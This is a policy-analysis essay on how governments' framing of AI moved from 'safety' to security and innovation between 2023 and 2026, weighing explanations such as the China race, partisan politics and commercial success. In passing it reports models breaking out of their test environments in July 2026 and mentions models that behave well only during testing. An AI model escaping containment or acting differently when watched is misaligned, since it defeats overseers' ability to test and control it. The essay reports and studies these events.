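In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. A prominent Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In 2023 Britain's technology secretary had called ChatGPT a Sputnik moment "for humanity".

Most of the turn away from safety came before R1, although R1 is a popular explanation for it. Trump had promised to cancel the 2023 order more than a year before R1's release, and France had already chosen the topics for the Paris summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) connects the summit's emphasis on access to the recommendations of the French national AI commission, which included a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a world organisation to set binding standards. R1 may have affected the mood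 in Paris a few weeks later and the race language in the July 2025 Action Plan, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

The belief in a race is older than R1 and did not always lead to deregulation. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden warned that AI "could spawn new threats" without safeguards, and insisted that America, not China, had to lead. His administration had restricted chip exports to China and required safety reports at home. China also fits this explanation poorly, because its standards committee wrote more about catastrophic risk in September 2025 than it had a year earlier, even though competition was intense.

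*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an arms race has made American politicians willing to sacrifice domestic rules. That may well be true of Congress, where Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China in May 2025. But belief in the race can't explain why only one party revoked the reporting duty, because leaders of both parties shared that belief.

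Military use is a related explanation. Kraus points to Ukraine's AI-assisted drones and to American defence contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Both give defence ministries a reason to want better AI, but Kraus does not show that any ministry asked for weaker civilian rules.

### "Safety" as a partisan word

Some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship. Elon Musk had been warning about "woke AI", and Trump's promises in 2023 and 2024 were as much about speech as innovation.

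The partisan reading explains what the administration kept, which rivalry does not. The administration kept tests of whether AI can help with weapons and cyberattacks, although these should have been among the first things to go if the aim was to remove whatever might slow American companies down. The 2025 Action Plan targeted misinformation, diversity and climate change instead. The partisan reading may also explain Britain's odd promise that its renamed institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

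The American argument about censorship does not help explain why the New Delhi text omits the word "safety". Most of the 91 countries and organisations that eventually endorsed the text had no stake in that argument.

### Profits and the missing catastrophe

Kraus also attributes the change in framing to AI's commercial success. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Ipsos polling found that optimism about AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10 percent in France and Germany and by 4 percent in the United States. The catastrophe people had warned about in 2023 had not happened.

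CEPA describes a gradual shift from Bletchley through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi, which fits a slow change in mood better than any single event. But the change in mood also correlates with other things that grew in those years, and Kraus gives no example of a minister who changed position because of revenue or polls.

The absence of a catastrophe was never a very good reason to relax. The British discussion paper of 2023 had judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to pose a significant risk of loss of control. On that assessment, two years without a catastrophe were to be expected.

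### The American turn of 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in his 2025 RUSI commentary that a major security incident involving a powerful future model might make governments worry again. Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials were discussing tests of new models within about a month, and Trump signed the order on 2 June.

The policies match the events that preceded them in content as well as timing, since each addressed a danger that had recently been demonstrated. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and the order's secret benchmark covers only hacking. An administration responding to general anxiety about AI would have had little reason to leave out biological weapons. After models broke out of their test environments in July, the September accord asked companies to ensure that their models did not enter other people's systems in unintended ways.

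Two facts complicate this explanation. The Pentagon's testing plan apparently predated Mythos, and David Sacks, who opposed the draft order, had stopped being Trump's AI adviser in March. His departure may have made things easier for supporters of oversight regardless of what Anthropic announced.

The influence of public opinion and the congressional elections is harder to judge. Americans voted in November, so the result cannot have caused the June order, the export directive or the accord. Officials may still have had voters in mind, especially with the accord, which was signed five weeks before the election. But the accord also came soon after the summer's incidents, which would explain both its timing and its wording, while the election would explain only its timing. Officials trying to reassure the public would also probably not have chosen a classified benchmark.

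The explanations match the main changes roughly as follows:

| Change | Best-fitting explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| France opposes binding rules for models, November 2023 | A national champion and its lobbying | Good on timing and access, weaker on influence |
| "Risk" becomes rarer in Seoul, May 2024 | A more optimistic mood and different hosts | Correlation only |
| The United States revokes the 2023 order, January 2025 | A new president, and the dispute over speech and bias | Strong, since he promised it in advance |
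| Britain renames its institute, February 2025 | Alignment with Washington | Timing and inference |
| New Delhi omits "risk" and "safety", February 2026 | India's aims and the need for many signatures | Plausible, but the first draft would be needed to check it |
| The June 2026 order | Demonstrated hacking ability | Fairly strong, since dates and contents match |
| The White House accord, September 2026 | The summer's incidents | Fairly strong on wording, weaker on timing |

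### Securitisation

Securitisation theory, from political science, explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers, become legitimate. The threat may or may not be real. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does in most countries, but governments treat only terrorism as an emergency.

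Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which codes appeared together. They then distinguished three ways of talking:

- In threat language there is an enemy, the matter is urgent, and exceptional measures are justified.
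- In risk language there are conditions that could lead to harm, and officials take precautions and build up resilience.
- In ordinary politics the issue is one good among others, to be traded off against them.

"Risk" was the most common category in Biden's 2023 order, at 42 percent of codings, compared with 20 percent for "regulation" and under 2 percent for "militarization". In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 11 percent of codings and "regulation" 3 percent, and the report referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's mandate shapes its language. They also noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but called this inconclusive. Their caution is sensible, because an executive order and a defence commission's report are different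 kinds of document, and 25 texts are too few to separate the effect of party from the effect of document type.

The theory distinguishes securitisation from use of the word "security". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the one-sentence statement on extinction as an attempt to securitise AI, with humanity as the thing under threat. By the theory's standard, the attempt mostly failed, because governments repeated parts of the warning at Bletchley but took no exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider even Biden's reporting duty compatible with normal politics, since drug makers and airlines face similar requirements.

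The June 2026 order presented American computer networks as under threat. The secrecy is typical of securitisation, but letting developers ignore the scheme is not. The export directive issued ten days later is much closer to an exceptional measure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access to models for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the researchers and companies who defend networks. It says the order strengthens the state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else.

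A national focus can help or harm everyone else, depending on the measure. If a government makes companies guard their model weights against China, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal. But if it responds to China by racing, other countries have more reason to race too. Both kinds of measure appeared in 2026. Repairing flaws in widely used software protects foreigners as well as Americans, whereas the export directive would have cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers.

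### What studies of policy language have found

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked whether governments mean the same thing when they use the same words. They collected policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and looked for pairs of words that appeared within the same 15-word stretch more often than chance would predict. They used these pairs to build a network for each jurisdiction, then measured which words had the most connections and which were connected to other well-connected words. They took the second group to show how a government puts its policy into practice.

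| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | "High risk" | "Risk" | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms linked to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan*, with score | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |
| What AI is treated as | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Infrastructure to keep stable |

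A notified body is an organisation that checks products before they go on sale in the EU. The scores measure how strongly two words are associated, where 0 means they appear together no more often than by chance and 1 means they always appear together.

The European result is well supported, but the American one is weak. "Health" appears in 975 of the 15-word windows in the European texts, while "robustness" appears in only 15 in the American texts. Because the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word is counted 15 times. The American finding about "robustness" therefore probably depends on a single use of the word, and the same is probably true of "reliability", which ranked second.

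Guo and Zhang also pool all three years, so they can compare jurisdictions but cannot show how any of them changed. They conclude that governments are regulating different objects under the same name, and that technical adjustments cannot reconcile the systems. China's chatbot rules fit the first claim well. The second seems too strong, because Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI in nuclear decisions without sharing a concept of AI safety.

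Sorting documents into safety and security is difficult even within one language. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used three AI classifiers to sort 883 policy documents by subject. The classifiers disagreed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security". Anyone who reports that governments moved from one to the other should say how they told the two apart.

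Most government talk about AI concerns neither. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Their calls for regulation or restriction were most often about copyright and protection for creative industries (36 percent) and least often about rules on algorithmic management and human oversight of workplace systems (13 percent). Falling behind in the AI economy was one of the threats they mentioned (15 percent), so some politicians use the innovation framing as a warning.

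In the African documents analysed in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, discussion of safety mostly concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Morocco gave the most attention to the risks of advanced AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that reports by American state committees acknowledged risks but consistently emphasised benefits.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes the Paris summit as confirming a shift in "global consensus" from safety to action. The parliamentary and African studies suggest that there was less consensus on safety to begin with. Frontier risk concerned a few executives, institutes and summit hosts, and many governments never took it up.

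### The case that governments are treating AI as normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a different picture of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they thought both utopians and pessimists did. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word did not mean unimportant.

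They developed the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, neither aligning models nor restricting access to them will be enough, and societies need to become better at absorbing harm. They describe this resilience as the most neglected of the available defences.

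This is advice to governments, but it also suggests a favourable reading of what they have done. After a burst of alarm in 2023, governments began to fit AI into institutions they already had. The American consumer regulator is investigating AI companies under its ordinary powers. China regulates chatbots much as it regulates other online services. The June 2026 order promotes resilience by having agencies help rural hospitals and small banks defend their networks.

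Other facts fit badly. The Trump administration cut the staff of its cybersecurity agency by a third, which weakened an institution that resilience depends on. Spy agencies do not usually run secret tests on ordinary products. The three authors would probably object to their work being used to defend the 2025 deregulation, since they want serious reform of institutions and not just fewer rules.

The reading would lose much of its support if governments created powers over AI that they claim over few other technologies, such as the power to shut down models in an emergency, which California is considering. The authors' view of AI can be tested separately. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they are testing whether agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents began to pass such tests,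 and AI then spread through the economy without the delays the authors expect, their argument would be much weaker.

### The case that governments retreated

Kraus thinks governments stopped preparing for a danger that was still growing. He lists measures that continued in 2025, including state laws, technical standards and joint testing by national institutes, but considers them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". His main worry is that there may not be enough time to build what is missing. The world has no AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and no reliable way to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, and developing these could take years.

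He fairly presents the opposing argument, that rules written later can suit the technology better. For instance, a law requiring one round of tests before release would be out of date if models kept learning while in use.

The International AI Safety Report supports his premise more than his conclusion. Bengio and colleagues thought the systems of late 2025 were not capable of causing severe loss of control, but warned that tests were becoming less reliable. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, has since gone further in a personal capacity. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that he wrote an open letter asking staff at frontier companies to consider leaving.

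Governments made many statements in 2023 but created few duties, so the "retreat" since then was real but smaller than the change in speeches suggests. The American measures of 2026 are evidence against any prediction that the retreat would continue, but not against Kraus's description of 2025, which he wrote in August of that year.

Good evidence that the danger had lessened would most weaken his view. Researchers might, for example, find a reliable way to detect models that behave well only during testing. The escapes of July 2026 were evidence that the danger had not lessened.

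### The case that mostly the labels changed

On this reading, officials described the work differently but continued it. The ministerial forewords to *International AI Safety Report* are an example. In the 2025 edition, published shortly before the Paris summit, the British and French ministers promised "no adoption of this technology without safety". A year later the British minister hoped that AI would bring "security, opportunity and growth", though the scientists' chapters still covered loss of control.

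The British institute is the best example of work continuing after a name change. *The Stories We Govern By* noted that the institute was still working on catastrophic risks half a year after it was renamed. The American centre also kept testing models for weapons and hacking risks under its new name.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which appeared in the week of the British renaming, granted that a new name can change nothing else, but warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". In *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (2025), Muller saw a related change in Britain, where AI and cybersecurity were merging in policy language.

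The warning was right about bias, which the British institute dropped, but has so far been wrong about loss of control, where the institute's work grew. The view that only the label changed is wrong about the American reporting duty, because no programme under another name replaced it. It would also be wrong about the British institute if money and staff moved steadily from alignment to crime and cyber defence. The new name could cause that shift slowly, by changing who applies for jobs there and which projects a minister is willing to defend, so the first two years are too short a period to show whether it will.
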